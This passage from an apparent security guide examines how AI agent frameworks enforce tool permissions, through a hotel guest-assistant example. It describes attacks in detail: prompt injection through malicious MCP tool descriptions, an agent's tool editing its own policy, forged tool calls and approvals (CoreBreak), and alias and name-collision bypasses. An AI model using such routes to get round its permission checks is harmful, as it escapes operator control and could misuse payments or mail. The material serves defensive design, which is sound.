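Under intersection, one layer can't grant a tool that another layer leaves out. Suppose the duty manager writes through the same website chat as the guests and needs `refund_payment`. Adding it to his own allow list has no effect, because the channel list has only two tools and `refund_payment` isn't one of them. The hotel would have to add it to the channel list and then exclude it for each guest, and any guest it missed could issue refunds. A better design identifies the manager by his staff login and starts him in a trusted context with its own layers. The intersection rule then holds within each context, and no layer has to cover both guests and the manager.

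In Moltis, an allow rule can't override a denial. In an example from its documentation, a channel denies `exec` and `browser`, and a sender whose own rule allows everything still can't use either tool. To give that sender access, an operator must move the denial to a narrower layer.

OpenClaw allows some exceptions by replacing one layer's setting before intersecting the lists. An agent's own profile overrides the global profile, and its sandbox list replaces the global sandbox list. Giving one agent the `full` profile when the global profile is `minimal` therefore expands that agent's tool set. The `alsoAllow` setting adds tools to a profile. The intersection formula applies to the lists that remain after these changes, so an auditor has to work out which lists those are.

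OpenClaw can restrict tools by sender, either globally or for one agent. An agent's rule overrides the global rule whenever it matches the sender, "even with an empty `{}` policy". If the global rule denies shell and file tools to all senders, adding a blank rule for all senders to one agent removes that denial for that agent. Someone reading the configuration file might mistake the blank rule for an unfinished line with no effect.

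Under intersection, losing a layer can only enlarge the effective set. A layer can go missing because of a typo in a channel's name, a file that failed to load or a setting that the program doesn't read. The last of these happens in Moltis, which stores settings for channel accounts managed through the web interface in a database and doesn't currently apply channel tool policies from there. An operator could save a policy for a Telegram group and get no restriction from it. The Moltis documentation recommends writing a restrictive global or provider policy before lifting the default ceiling.

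Microsoft's draft requires the engine to refuse an action if it hits an error while reading a policy. But if the engine evaluates a plain list of policies and has loaded none, the draft requires it to allow the action by default. A public agent should refuse in both cases.

With debug logging on, Moltis writes a line for each layer it merges, so a missing line means the layer was empty or didn't match the run. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes log entries that give the rule, the configuration key and the tools removed. Before opening the guest assistant to visitors, the hotel can send one message as a guest and check that every layer it wrote appears in the log.

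### What an empty allow list means

A reader might expect a blank allow list to permit nothing. In several programs it permits everything:

| Software | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moltis | No layer has an entry in its allow list | Every tool that no layer denies, within the ceiling |
| nexo-rs | `allowed_tools` is empty | Every registered tool |
| Microsoft's draft | `allowed_tools` is empty | Every tool |
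| tkach | The allow list is empty | No tools |
| OpenClaw | An explicit allow list leaves no callable tool | The run stops before the model receives the prompt |
| OpenClaw | The `gatewayPolicy` list is empty | No tools |

Treating an empty allow list as permission to use every tool is convenient for a personal assistant, because its owner can install the program and use it without writing any rules. On a public agent, it is dangerous because deleting the last entry gives the agent every tool. Suppose the guest assistant's list contains only `search_rooms`, and an employee deletes that entry because the booking system is down for repairs. Under the nexo-rs rule, recorded in *ADR 0004 — Per-agent tool sandboxing at registry build time*, the guest assistant goes from one tool to eleven.

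A script can cause the same accident. If the hotel's script computes the intersection of two allow lists, one containing only `search_rooms` and the other only `create_ticket`, the result is correctly empty because no tool is on both lists. But if the script writes that result into a configuration where an empty list means "no restriction", the configuration allows every tool instead of none.

The remedy is to store a missing allow list and an empty one as different values. tkach does this with two policies, one that allows every tool and one that allows only the names in a set. A test confirms that an empty set denies everything. If the software can't distinguish the two cases, an operator can explicitly deny `*`, as Moltis does by default for guests on messaging services.

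OpenClaw's early stop addresses a related fault, such as when an agent may use only `query_db` but nobody has enabled the plugin that provides it. The stop doesn't prove that a blank allow list is safe. OpenClaw's documentation says that a *non-empty* allow list blocks every tool not on it, which suggests that an ordinary blank one blocks nothing.

An allow rule can also override an approval requirement. Docker's agent configuration checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then the list of actions that need a person's approval, so a tool that matches an allow rule never reaches the approval list. If the hotel allowed `*` for staff and listed `refund_payment` for approval, refunds would go out without approval.

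### Tools that arrive after the filter

Even correctly merged allow and deny rules can't block a tool that is never checked against them. OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) describes such a defect in OpenClaw (CVE-2026-44998). OpenClaw filtered its core tools through the full chain of policies and then added tools from bundled MCP servers and language servers (background programs that supply information about source code). A bundled tool could therefore stay available even if the operator's profile, deny list, owner-only rule or sandbox policy excluded it.

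If F is the filter, T the core tools and B the bundled ones, the old program computed

E = F(T) ∪ B

and version 2026.4.20 computes

E = F(T) ∪ F(B)

The fix applies the policies to the bundled tools before merging them with the rest. As long as each rule evaluates a tool independently of the others, this gives the same result as filtering the whole set at the end. However, a developer could later add a third source of tools and forget to filter it. A final check of the assembled set, immediately before the program uses it, would cover that source too.

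The defect affected only operators who had configured a bundled source and had a policy that should have restricted it. The advisory rates it 4.8 out of 10, and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.20* gives it 2.3, partly because VulnCheck counts no effect on other systems. Neither score is much of a guide to the risk at a particular installation, which depends on what the bundled tools can do. At a hotel, a tool that reads guests' bookings could do far more harm than one that looks up function names.

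A test for this kind of defect denies one tool from each source, then inspects the final set of tools the program assembles. The OpenClaw fix covers both ordinary runs and compaction, in which the program condenses a long conversation, so the test should too.

A filter can also sit in the wrong part of the program. In *ADR-093* (2026), the software company Netresearch describes correcting this mistake in its AI extension for TYPO3, a system for managing websites. The extension had applied each configuration's tool restrictions only in the code behind one test page, which was enough while that page was the only way to start an agent. Version 0.23.0 then let other extensions call the underlying loop directly, and any that did so would have received every globally enabled tool. Netresearch says the only production caller already applied the restriction itself, so the record describes no known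 misuse.

Netresearch moved the check into the loop, where every caller has to pass it. A caller's list of tools is now treated as a request, and the configuration determines which of those tools the caller gets. The loop repeats the check when a paused run resumes, in case an administrator tightened the rules while the run was waiting for approval. However, the new checks are optional components, and a unit test that omits them runs only the older ones and could pass without reaching the restriction. At least one test should therefore use the program as it runs in production.

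### When the agent can edit its own limits

The merge formulas compute the effective set from the current allow and deny lists. If a tool in that set can change the lists, the set describes what the agent can do only until the agent changes them.

OpenClaw had two defects of this kind in `gateway`, its owner-only tool for changing settings. According to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-45001, the settings OpenClaw failed to protect from the model included the sandbox policy, plugin activation, the list of MCP servers and the gateway's own authentication.

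OpenClaw version 2026.4.20 extended the list of protected settings and closed two indirect ways of changing a setting, through one agent's overrides and through a single entry in a list. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), which covers CVE-2026-45006, reports that the longer list still lagged behind the growing configuration. Version 2026.4.23 instead let the model change a few named settings, such as prompt and model options, and refused all other changes.

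A test that read the configuration's schema and tried to change every setting in it would probably have caught both defects. The test should require a refusal for every setting outside a short approved list. It then covers new settings automatically, and fails as soon as a hand-kept deny list omits one.

The advisory for the second defect rates it 8.8, although only an owner's session could reach the tool. According to the advisory, OpenClaw's security model doesn't treat the LLM as trusted. Planted text can reach the LLM even in an owner's session, so the owner's login doesn't show that the owner wanted the settings changed. The changes also survived a restart, so one manipulated turn could have loosened the limits on later sessions.

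A tool that can edit policy has to count as privileged, at least as dangerous as the most dangerous tool it can enable. Suppose the hotel gave the guest assistant a fourth tool, `update_settings`, so that visitors could choose a language. If that tool could also write to the allow list, a visitor could add `refund_payment` and then call it. Each call would be in the effective set when it was made. The condition E ⊆ P therefore has to hold after any sequence of permitted calls, and an engineer can't confirm it by checking only the first turn.

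Some tools can edit policy even though they weren't written to do so. `write_file` can if it has access to the configuration file, and `run_shell` can if its operating-system account is allowed to change that file. The same is true of a tool with a database login if the program keeps its permissions in that database.

According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Tool and agent permissions*, the `gateway` tool can no longer write to the configuration. It is still restricted to the owner because reading the configuration can reveal secrets. Agents request lasting changes through another tool, `openclaw`, which accepts only defined operations and rechecks the session's authority before carrying one out. A person must approve changes requested in a restricted session, but not in one with full access, which can be the default. Planted text in an owner's session might therefore still produce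 a permitted change that nobody reviewed.

The same page advises operators to deny `gateway`, `cron`, `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send` to any agent that handles untrusted content. The list omits `openclaw`. That tool has its own owner checks, and the smaller profiles leave it out, but operators should still deny it because a public agent has no use for it. At the hotel, the configuration file can belong to an operating-system account that neither assistant uses, with read-only access for the programs. A person then has to log in to change the guests' tools.

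## One operation under several names

Most of the rules so far name tools, but the hotel cares about effects. If it adds `send_email` to a deny list, the dispatcher refuses requests for `send_email`. The hotel wanted to stop all mail from leaving its address, and a list of forbidden names doesn't guarantee that.

The same tool can have more than one name. OpenClaw, for example, accepts `bash` as another name for its shell tool, `exec`. According to langcraft-flux's *Skills & Tools*, a third-party walkthrough of the source code, OpenClaw converts `bash` to `exec` when it reads a policy, so a rule for either name covers both. A program without this step could block the tool under one name but run it under the other.

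Renaming a tool creates the same problem. OpenClaw's *Overview* explains that the tool for inspecting images, formerly `image`, is now `view_image`, and that operators must update rules that use the old name. A repair command makes this change in supported settings and in the tool lists saved with automated jobs.

A tool's on-screen label may be another name again. Claude Code displays "Stop Task" for a tool whose real name is `TaskStop`, and a rule that uses the label matches nothing. Claude Code warns at startup about a deny rule that matches no known tool, but the check skips names that contain an underscore. All eleven of the hotel's tool names contain one, so a deny rule that misspells `refund_payment` would produce no warning.

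A wrapper, a tool that calls another tool, can also bypass the list. Suppose the hotel adds `confirm_booking`, which fills in a letter and passes it to the function behind `send_email`. Denying `send_email` doesn't stop `confirm_booking` from calling that function. Some wrappers take the inner tool's name as an argument, as OpenClaw's `tool_call` does for large catalogues, so a check on the outer name alone would miss the inner tool.

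Finally, a different tool can have the same effect. A browser signed in to the hotel's webmail can send a message. `http_request` can reach the payment provider's web interface, and `run_shell` can do both and change files as well. These tools don't share names or code with the ones they replace, so a table of aliases won't connect them. OpenClaw warns that its tool policy is based on tool names and "does not inspect side effects inside `exec`". Denying the three tools that write and edit files therefore doesn't make an agent read-only if it still has `exec`.

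The guest assistant's limit of three tools already excludes most tools that perform the same operation under different names. These equivalent tools matter more for deny lists and approval rules, and whenever someone proposes a fourth tool for guests.

### Resolving the name once

The dispatcher can deal with second names and wrappers by handling every call in this order:

1. Resolve the requested name to one canonical identifier, a fixed internal name for the tool. If the name is unknown, refuse the call.
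2. Look up the tool's family, or families, in a table that a developer has reviewed.
3. Decide whether the current context may use that identifier and whether any rule denies one of its families.
4. Run the function attached to the registry entry from step 1, without looking up the name again.

A wrapper's inner call has to go through the same four steps, with the context of the original caller.

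The last step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the check resolves a name n with one lookup, c(n), and the execution code resolves it again with another, x(n). The program then tests whether c(n) ∈ P but runs x(n). A private tool gets through whenever

c(n) ∈ P and x(n) ∉ P

If a program looks up a tool once to check it and again to run it, the two lookups might return different objects because only one of them resolves an alias, or because someone replaced the registry entry in between. The program can avoid this by running the object it has just checked, without a second lookup.

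Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found a mismatch of this kind in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They connected it to two MCP servers that each offered a tool called `send_email`. Cursor prefixed each tool's name with its server's name, so the model could choose between the two. But when Cursor ran the call, it ignored the prefix and used the first `send_email` in its list, which followed the server order in the configuration file. If a rule had allowed only the second server's tool, a request for that tool could have passed the check and run the first server's code.

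The same experiments covered three other programs, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. None of the four checked that a tool the model requested was still on the current list. After someone removed a server, the model could still request one of that server's tools from earlier in the conversation, and the program would attempt the call. These calls failed because the tool no longer existed. The result could be worse if a new server had taken over the name, so names from an old conversation also need to be resolved in the current registry.

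Codog, an agent program written in Go, follows much of the four-step order. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev describes a function, `CanonicalToolName`, that turns a name or known alias into the registry's own name for both the permission check and execution. A successful check produces an `AuthorizedExecution`, an object that only the registry can create in runnable form. It resembles Hardy's ticket because other code can use the object but can't create one just by naming a tool. However, its `Execute` method takes the arguments again. Unless the program compares them with the arguments it approved, a caller could get approval for a refund of €20 and run one of €2,000. Storing the approved arguments in the object would be safer.

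### A provider with two names

Other names in a policy need the same treatment. For example, OpenClaw's rules can name model providers, and a provider can have aliases. Security advisory GHSA-p39j-x9h5-q66m (CVE-2026-53809) describes a defect in which OpenClaw's embedded agent runner could compare the policy with an alias instead of the provider's canonical identity.

If an operator denied a bundled tool for one provider and a request selected that provider by its alias, the comparison could fail to match the deny rule and leave the tool available. According to the advisory reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55406* (2026), the defect was limited to installations where the affected feature was enabled and reachable. Its practical impact depended on the configuration and on whether less trusted input could reach that code.

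OpenClaw fixed the defect in version 2026.4.25. Operators who could not yet update were safest avoiding provider aliases wherever a tool policy depended on the provider. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.25* (2026) rates the severity at 4.8 out of 10 on the current version of the standard scale and 3.8 on the previous one. A June 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation. A test for this defect would compute the effective set under the provider's canonical name and under each alias, and require identical results.

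### Families defined by effect

The hotel needs tool families to cover cases such as a browser that can open webmail, which resolving names doesn't address. Each family contains every tool that can produce a given kind of effect. Tool names vary between programs, so the examples below are a starting point for an inventory.

| Family and effect | Usual names | Other tools with the same effect | Credential or right whose absence stops it |
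|---|---|---|---|
| **Shell:** runs a program on the server | `run_shell`, `exec`, `bash`, `PowerShell` | Code interpreters, terminal tools, schedulers that run commands, MCP servers that start programs | The operating-system right to start other programs |
| **Filesystem:** reads or changes files | `read_file`, `write_file`, `edit`, `apply_patch` | Shell commands, file search, upload tools, a browser that can open local files | The account's permission to read or write those files |
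| **Email:** sends mail from the hotel's address | `send_email`, `outlook__send_mail` | A browser signed in to webmail, an HTTP request to the mail service, a shell command, a ticket system that emails customers | The mail password, the mail service's access key and any webmail session |
| **Payments:** moves money | `refund_payment`, `create_payout` | A browser signed in to the payment provider, an HTTP request to the provider, a shell command, a database tool that can queue a refund | The provider's access key and any signed-in session |

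Keeping the credentials in the last column out of the guest assistant's process also blocks equivalent tools that nobody thought of. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, recommends giving an MCP server a token that can access only what its tools need, and separating read and write paths. It cites GitHub's agent workflows as an example. They run GitHub's MCP server in read-only mode and send writes through a separate job with its own permissions.

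Removing a tool's credential works only if no other component will act on the tool's behalf without it. Some mail servers accept messages without a password from machines on their own network, and a database tool may not need a payment key if another program pays out whatever is in the queue. The hotel should therefore try to produce the effect from inside the guest process instead of only checking that the password is absent.

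One tool can belong to several families. Let F(t) be the set of families for a tool t, and let D be the set of denied families. The program should then remove every tool for which

F(t) ∩ D ≠ ∅

that is, every tool with at least one denied family. At the hotel, denying the name `send_email` removes one tool of the eleven. Denying the email family removes `run_shell` and `http_request` too, and also `spawn_agent` unless the second agent lacks all of these tools. `write_file` belongs on the list if it can save a script that the server later runs. `create_ticket`, which guests may use, belongs there if the ticket system emails whatever address a visitor types in.

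This can remove tools the operator wants to keep. A strict ban on email, for example, would take the shell away from a staff assistant that needs it to restart the booking system. The hotel could keep the shell and run the assistant without mail credentials or a network route to the mail server, or it could replace the shell with a `restart_booking` tool that takes no arguments.

To decide which families a tool belongs to, a developer should look at its code and the credentials it can use, because its name and description are poor evidence. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, but its specification requires programs to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Until someone has checked a new tool, it is safest to assume that it belongs to every family. Similarly, Codog requires the highest permission level, `danger-full-access`,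 for any tool that runs a local program and has no permission level set.

### OpenClaw's groups

OpenClaw has thirteen ready-made tool groups that an operator can put in an allow or deny list. For example, `group:fs` contains `read`, `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch`. The groups save typing, and some come close to a family, but they aren't defined by effect.

The group for running commands, `group:runtime`, contains `exec`, `process` and `code_execution`. OpenClaw's tool overview lists `terminal`, which uses shared operator terminals, under the same heading, but its group is `group:ui`, which also contains the browser. Denying only `group:runtime` therefore doesn't deny `terminal`. `group:messaging` contains only `message`. An Outlook tool from an MCP server would fall into `group:plugins`, and a browser that can open webmail is in `group:ui`. There is no group for payments. `group:openclaw`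 leaves out `exec` and the main file tools, although its name suggests that it covers every built-in tool.

To deny email, an OpenClaw operator has to combine several tool groups and individual tool names, then check the resulting list after each update. The walkthrough by langcraft-flux lists the file group's members as `read`, `write`, `edit` and `glob`, which differs from OpenClaw's current list. The walkthrough is either out of date or mistaken, so an operator should rely on the list in the installed version.

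Claude Code extends some denials automatically. In Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, shell commands run through a tool called `mcp__workspace__bash` instead of `Bash`. A rule that denies the whole `Bash` tool also blocks this one, but a rule that allows `Bash` doesn't allow it. This asymmetry is sensible because a ban on the shell should cover every shell, while permission for one tool shouldn't extend to another that may run with different powers.

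### Denying a tool or only some of its arguments

Claude Code lets an operator deny a whole tool with the rule `Bash`, or deny only some uses of it with a pattern such as `Bash(rm *)`, which covers commands that begin with `rm`, the command for deleting files. The first rule removes the tool, while the second leaves it available and checks each command's text against the pattern.

Claude Code takes several steps to make the comparison reliable. It splits a compound command into parts and applies a deny rule if any part matches. It strips certain wrapper programs, such as `timeout`, before matching. In PowerShell, the Windows command language, a rule for `Get-ChildItem` also covers its common aliases `gci`, `ls` and `dir`. But a pattern for Bash "isn't a security boundary around the program". Pattern rules on shell text have failed in released versions of coding agents, including Gemini CLI,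 and developers have patched those failures.

File rules have a similar limit. A rule against reading a file covers Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not a script that opens the file itself. The rule also has to use the right tool name. Claude Code accepts a deny rule such as `Grep(docs/**)` but never applies it to searches, so an operator who wants to stop the search tool from reading that folder has to write `Read(docs/**)`.

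Rules on structured arguments don't require parsing shell commands, but they can still miss a different name for the same thing. `Agent(model:opus)` matches a request to start a second agent if the model argument is the alias `opus`, but not if the argument is the same model's full identifier or is left out. This behaviour is documented, so an operator can allow for it by denying the whole `Agent` tool or by writing a rule for each name, though separate rules still miss a request with no model argument.

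For a public agent, denying the whole tool is much easier to verify than blocking commands by pattern, because an engineer only has to show that no call to the tool succeeds. With a pattern rule, the engineer has to consider every command that might have the forbidden effect. Patterns are still useful for staff when used with a sandbox, because they can catch an ordinary mistake before it deletes something.

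### Names supplied by MCP servers

The hotel names its own tools, but each MCP server names the tools it offers. Under the protocol, tool names should be unique within a server but need not be unique across servers, so two servers can both offer `search`. A program that connects to several servers should distinguish their tools, for example by adding a prefix for each server. The hotel should take that prefix from its own configuration rather than from the name a server reports for itself, because another server can report the same name.

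OpenClaw joins a server's name to the tool's, as in `docs__read_docs`, and an operator can write `docs__*` to cover every tool from the `docs` server. To build a safe prefix, OpenClaw replaces unusual characters with hyphens. Servers configured as `front.desk` and `front desk` would both become `front-desk`, and OpenClaw may add a suffix to separate them, so an operator should copy the final name from OpenClaw instead of guessing it. If OpenClaw can't obtain the tool list of a server that a rule restricts, it leaves the server out and records the problem.

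Server names can also be ambiguous in Claude Code. If one server is called `reports` and another `reports__v2`, a deny rule for `reports` covers the tools of both. An allow rule for `reports` doesn't match the tools of `reports__v2`, so the ambiguity can only cause extra tools to be blocked.

Spring AI, a Java framework, keeps both tools when two names collide and renames the later one. According to Spring's *Class DefaultMcpToolNamePrefixGenerator*, a second tool called `search` would become `alt_1_search`. But if the servers connected in a different order after a restart, the plain name might go to the other server's tool, and a rule that allows `search` would then permit different code to run. Moltis avoids this by rejecting duplicates.

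A prefix is only text, so another tool's name can begin with the same one. Moltis replaced its prefix check with typed source labels, which are more specific. For an MCP tool, the label includes the server's name. For a WASM component, it includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the component's contents, so two different components get different labels even if their tools have the same name.

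Names can also mislead without colliding. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a malicious `generate_support_incident` offered alongside a genuine `create_support_ticket`. Other names use Unicode characters that look identical to ordinary letters. The MCP specification recommends only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, and a registry that rejects all other characters blocks these lookalikes. It would still accept `generate_support_incident`, which is a valid name, unless it allowed only the exact identifiers that someone has approved.

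### Definitions that change after approval

A tool can change after it is approved. MCP lets a server change its list of tools and notify connected programs when it does. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that the protocol cannot pin a tool's description to a version, so a server that passed an audit can behave differently later. Li and Gao found that the programs they tested fetched updated descriptions without validating them. Some users also start a server with a command that downloads its latest release every time, so the code can change too.

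A changed description can do harm even if the tool never runs. In one of Li and Gao's experiments, a malicious tool's description led the model to change the recipient of an email it sent with a legitimate tool. The attack worked in most combinations of model and program in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, and sometimes displayed a refusal but made the call anyway. The condition E ⊆ P can hold during such an attack, because the tool that sends the email is permitted and only its arguments are wrong. The hotel therefore has to keep unapproved descriptions out of the visible set as well as unapproved tools out of the effective set.

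*ETDI* (2025), a proposed extension to MCP, would have each provider sign a tool's whole definition: its name, description, schemas, version and required permissions. The agent program would verify the signature when it discovers the tool. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes how this would work with fixed version numbers, where any functional change needs a new signature and fresh authorisation. A signature shows who published the definition and that nobody has altered it since, but a provider that turned malicious could sign a harmful new version too, so the hotel would depend on the person who reviews the change.

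The hotel can get much of the benefit without waiting for providers to adopt ETDI. When someone approves a tool, the program stores a hash of its complete definition. Each time the server sends the definition again, the program hashes it again and withholds the tool if the hashes differ. The hash has to cover the descriptions of individual arguments, since *MCPThreatHive* reports that attackers can hide instructions there too. Some attackers use invisible characters, so the person who first reviews the tool needs a view that reveals them.

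Neither a signature nor a stored hash of the definition covers the code behind it. If a server runs on the hotel's own machine, the hotel can install a fixed version and update it deliberately. But a remote server's operator can replace the code at any time without changing the definition. If the hotel uses a remote server to look up restaurant opening hours, it should give that server no token for its mail, files or payments, and send only the guest information the lookup needs.

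## Tool calls that the model never made

Checks on tool names and families cover only the calls that pass through them, and a call can reach the dispatcher without coming from the model. Some programs have a web endpoint that runs a named tool for anyone with the right login. Others rebuild a conversation from saved or submitted messages, which may contain a tool call. A program may also resume a paused run from stored data, or release a pending call when it receives a message that appears to contain a person's approval.

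An outsider who can write any of this data can put a request for `refund_payment` in it directly. The hotel's prompt, its content filters and the short list of tools it shows the guest assistant have no effect on that request, because all three act on what the model reads or writes. The effective set still applies, so a dispatcher that uses the guests' three-tool table will refuse the call. The dangerous entry points are those that use the full registry and those that let an outsider write into a staff session.

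### CoreBreak

Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of a company called Stealth, presented several defects of this kind at the security conference Black Hat USA 2026 under the name CoreBreak. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the affected programs accepted data shaped like a model's tool call without checking that a model turn had authorised it. The conditions for an attack differed a good deal:

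| Product | What the program trusted | What an attacker needed | Severity (out of 10) | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness (CVE-2026-18830) | A tool call in the caller's last message | A valid login to the service | 8.6 | On Amazon's servers by 31 July 2026 |
| Google's Agent Development Kit for Python (CVE-2026-18236) | An approval in the session history | A way to add or change events in that history | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, 16 July 2026 |
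| Vercel's `@ai-sdk/harness-codex` (CVE-2026-64650) | The text of a process's command line | Code already running in the sandbox | 6.3 | Version 1.0.29, 10 July 2026 |
| Vercel's `@ai-sdk/harness-opencode` (CVE-2026-64651) | The text of a process's command line | Code already running in the sandbox | 6.3 | Version 1.0.28, 10 July 2026 |

In each case, the attacker could reach only the tools the operator had connected. The vendors' advisories don't address whether anyone used these paths before the fixes. Ingber and Ivgi sent the vendors working demonstrations but haven't published them.

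### Amazon: a call in the last message

The AgentCore harness is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that runs agents for customers, whose applications send it messages in `InvokeHarness` requests. A model calls a tool by writing a tool-use block, which names the tool and its arguments. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message in a request contained such a block, the service could run the tool without calling the model. AWS now rejects tool-use blocks in the last message before they reach the agent's loop, whichever tool they name.

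Only an authenticated user could do this, and here that user would be the hotel's own web server. If the server copied messages from a visitor's browser straight into the request, a forged call would arrive under the hotel's login, making the server a confused deputy.

Some functions run on the customer's side, so the application has to send their results back to the model. According to AWS's *Security and access controls*, the harness stores the model's call in the session, and the application returns only the result. A result that doesn't match a pending call can't resume the function.

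Other parts of the request can still do harm. A caller who controls the model settings can make the harness send the request meant for the model provider, including its signature and session credentials, to an address he chooses. A caller who controls the `skills` field can load his own instructions and scripts. AWS passes both through unchecked and leaves the filtering to its customers. The hotel's server should therefore take only the message text from the visitor and build the rest of the request itself.

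### The path that remains in Strands

The researchers say AWS built the harness on Strands Agents, an open-source library for building agents. The library's Python version still skips the model when the latest message contains a tool call. The Hacker News found the code in the main branch on 5 August 2026. An April pull request to remove this shortcut, which included a warning about injected calls, was closed in June without being merged.

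trackr.live's *CoreBreak* points out that the shortcut is useful for resuming a call the agent had already made, and that this is safe as long as the history contains only messages that the library produced. The shortcut becomes a vulnerability when an application lets callers write into that history.

AWS regards that as the customer's responsibility. Its documentation leaves input validation to customers and warns that agents running on AgentCore without the managed harness get no server-side protection from the service against forged calls. Ingber and Ivgi told The Hacker News that AWS had given them the same answer about Strands and had changed the documentation instead of the code. They don't appear to have published a fuller rebuttal.

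AWS has a point, since a library can't tell where an application got its messages. But the Strands code also has a narrower branch that restores a call the agent itself stored before an interruption, so at least some paused runs can resume without trusting the last message in the list. AWS also isn't entirely consistent about how it divides responsibilities. *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* makes the customer responsible for validating `InvokeHarness` input, while the harness page lists the structure of that request among AWS's responsibilities.

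Strands Agents' documentation now warns explicitly, in *Trusted Message History*, that whoever writes a tool call into the last message "chooses the tool and its arguments outright". It advises developers to build the history from their own application's data. An application that has to accept history from a caller should strip tool calls from the end, repeating the check until the final message contains none. If the last two messages each contain only a forged call, a single pass would delete the last one and leave the other as the final message.

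Stripping doesn't remove forged results, which can mislead the model even though no tool runs. A visitor could add a false result from `search_rooms` that prices the best suite at one euro, and the guest assistant might then confirm the price. The hotel avoids both problems by keeping the history on its own server and accepting only a single string from the browser. The server has to check that the input is a string. According to trackr.live, a common line of code that supplies a default greeting when the prompt is missing also passes on a list of structured blocks if the caller sends one instead of text.

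### Google: an approval for a different call

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a developer mark a tool as needing confirmation. When the model requests that tool, ADK pauses and sends a confirmation request with an identifier. A person's answer includes the same identifier and a field indicating whether the call may go ahead.

Before ADK version 2.5.0, an attacker who could write to the session history could forge the answer. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, ADK didn't verify that the tool belonged to the running agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the arguments matched the original call. If a hotel's duty manager had approved a refund for one booking, the attacker could have substituted another booking and a larger amount. The attacker could also have approved a call that the model never made.

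Google added the three checks. According to trackr.live, a stored approval from an installation that ran an earlier version doesn't by itself prove that the call the person saw was the one that ran.

ADK 2.5.0 also fixed a defect in resumable mode, which lets a paused run continue later. ADK had accepted function calls inside messages marked as written by the user and could run any registered tool those calls named. It now rejects such calls. The researchers said Google issued no CVE for this defect because resumable mode is new and off by default. An auditor who searches only for CVE-2026-18236 would miss it.

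Version 2.5.0 is no longer recent enough, because a later flaw in ADK's web interface, CVE-2026-79696, affects versions from 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.7.0 (Lutra Security, *Remote Code Execution in Google ADK for Python*, 2026). If the testing tool pytest is installed, an unauthenticated attacker can run code on the server by making it replay a crafted test session.

Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, fixed a forged-approval problem in its own AI SDK in June 2026. The acknowledgement credits Anthropic's security team and its model Claude. The SDK can now sign each approval with a secret key, so a browser can't forge or alter one, and it validates a tool's input again before a paused run resumes. Developers have to turn signing on themselves.

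### Vercel: a process with the right words in its command line

The two Vercel packages in CoreBreak connect an application to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The agent works in a sandbox, and the application outside can offer it tools, for example to look up a secret or deploy a website. A relay carries the agent's tool calls out of the sandbox.

The relay has to distinguish the agent's calls from those of other programs in the sandbox. It checked each process's command line, the text that started it, and accepted the process if that text contained the path of an approved helper script. Any program can have that path in its command line, so hostile code in the sandbox could call the outside tools without the model. According to *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an attack also required Linux and an active session with at least one outside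 tool. The hostile code could come from an infected software package that the project used, for example.

Vercel removed the check on the command line. The relay now requires what the NVD entry calls "exact, short-lived, one-time authorization" for each call, which must match a tool name and input that the relay has observed in the model's output. For operators who couldn't update, the advisories suggested keeping untrusted code out of the sandbox and offering only harmless tools from outside it.

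An automated scanner may misreport these two defects. The description in NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* names the OpenCode package, but the entry concerns the Codex package. The Hacker News found that the other record contradicts itself about the fixed version. An operator should therefore compare the installed versions with Vercel's advisories.

### Entry points that run tools by design

Some entry points are meant to run tools without a model. Strands lets application code call a tool directly by name, which is useful when no model is needed to choose the tool. The hotel's booking page could reasonably call `search_rooms` this way when a visitor picks dates from a calendar. AgentCore has a separate request that runs a shell command in an agent's session, and AWS advises customers not to grant access to it to everyone who is allowed to talk to the agent.

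OpenClaw's gateway has a web endpoint of this kind, `/tools/invoke`, which requires a login and should offer only a limited set of tools. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) reports that before OpenClaw 2026.2.14, the endpoint didn't deny session-control tools by default. A caller with a gateway login could use `sessions_spawn` or `sessions_send` to start or direct other agents, which might have more tools than the endpoint was meant to offer.

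The advisory combines this with a second weakness. Some clients that connected through ACP, a protocol for attaching other programs to an agent, could automatically approve requests for risky tools, so an operator might have relied on human approval that nobody gave. The advisory rates the combination at 8.8 out of 10, mainly for misconfigured or exposed installations.

The endpoint exists for calls that no model made, so checking whether a model made the call would not have helped here. The endpoint needed its own limit on which tools it could call. Each such entry point at the hotel should have a list of permitted tools that starts empty, and should take the caller's context from the verified login like any other route.

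### Tying each call to an authorisation

The fixes to AgentCore, ADK and the Vercel relay all prevent the dispatcher from running a tool just because a message has the shape of a tool call. Vercel's fix is the most general because it works wherever the message comes from. In its guidance on agent security, AWS similarly recommends a fixed check outside the model before a tool runs, however the agent arrived at the call.

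The authorisation that the dispatcher requires for a tool call has to name the tool, the arguments and the context, and it has to expire and work only once. If it proved only that a model turn had taken place, an attacker could wait for an innocent turn and attach his own call to it. If it named the tool but not the arguments, he could change the amount of a refund. If it left out the context, a guest could present an authorisation from a staff session. Without an expiry time, a call that staff abandoned in March could run in June. If the authorisation worked more than once, one approved refund could go out ten times.

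These conditions combine into a short procedure. Here `context` is the verified session and its public or trusted label, and `registry[context]` is that context's tool table.

```
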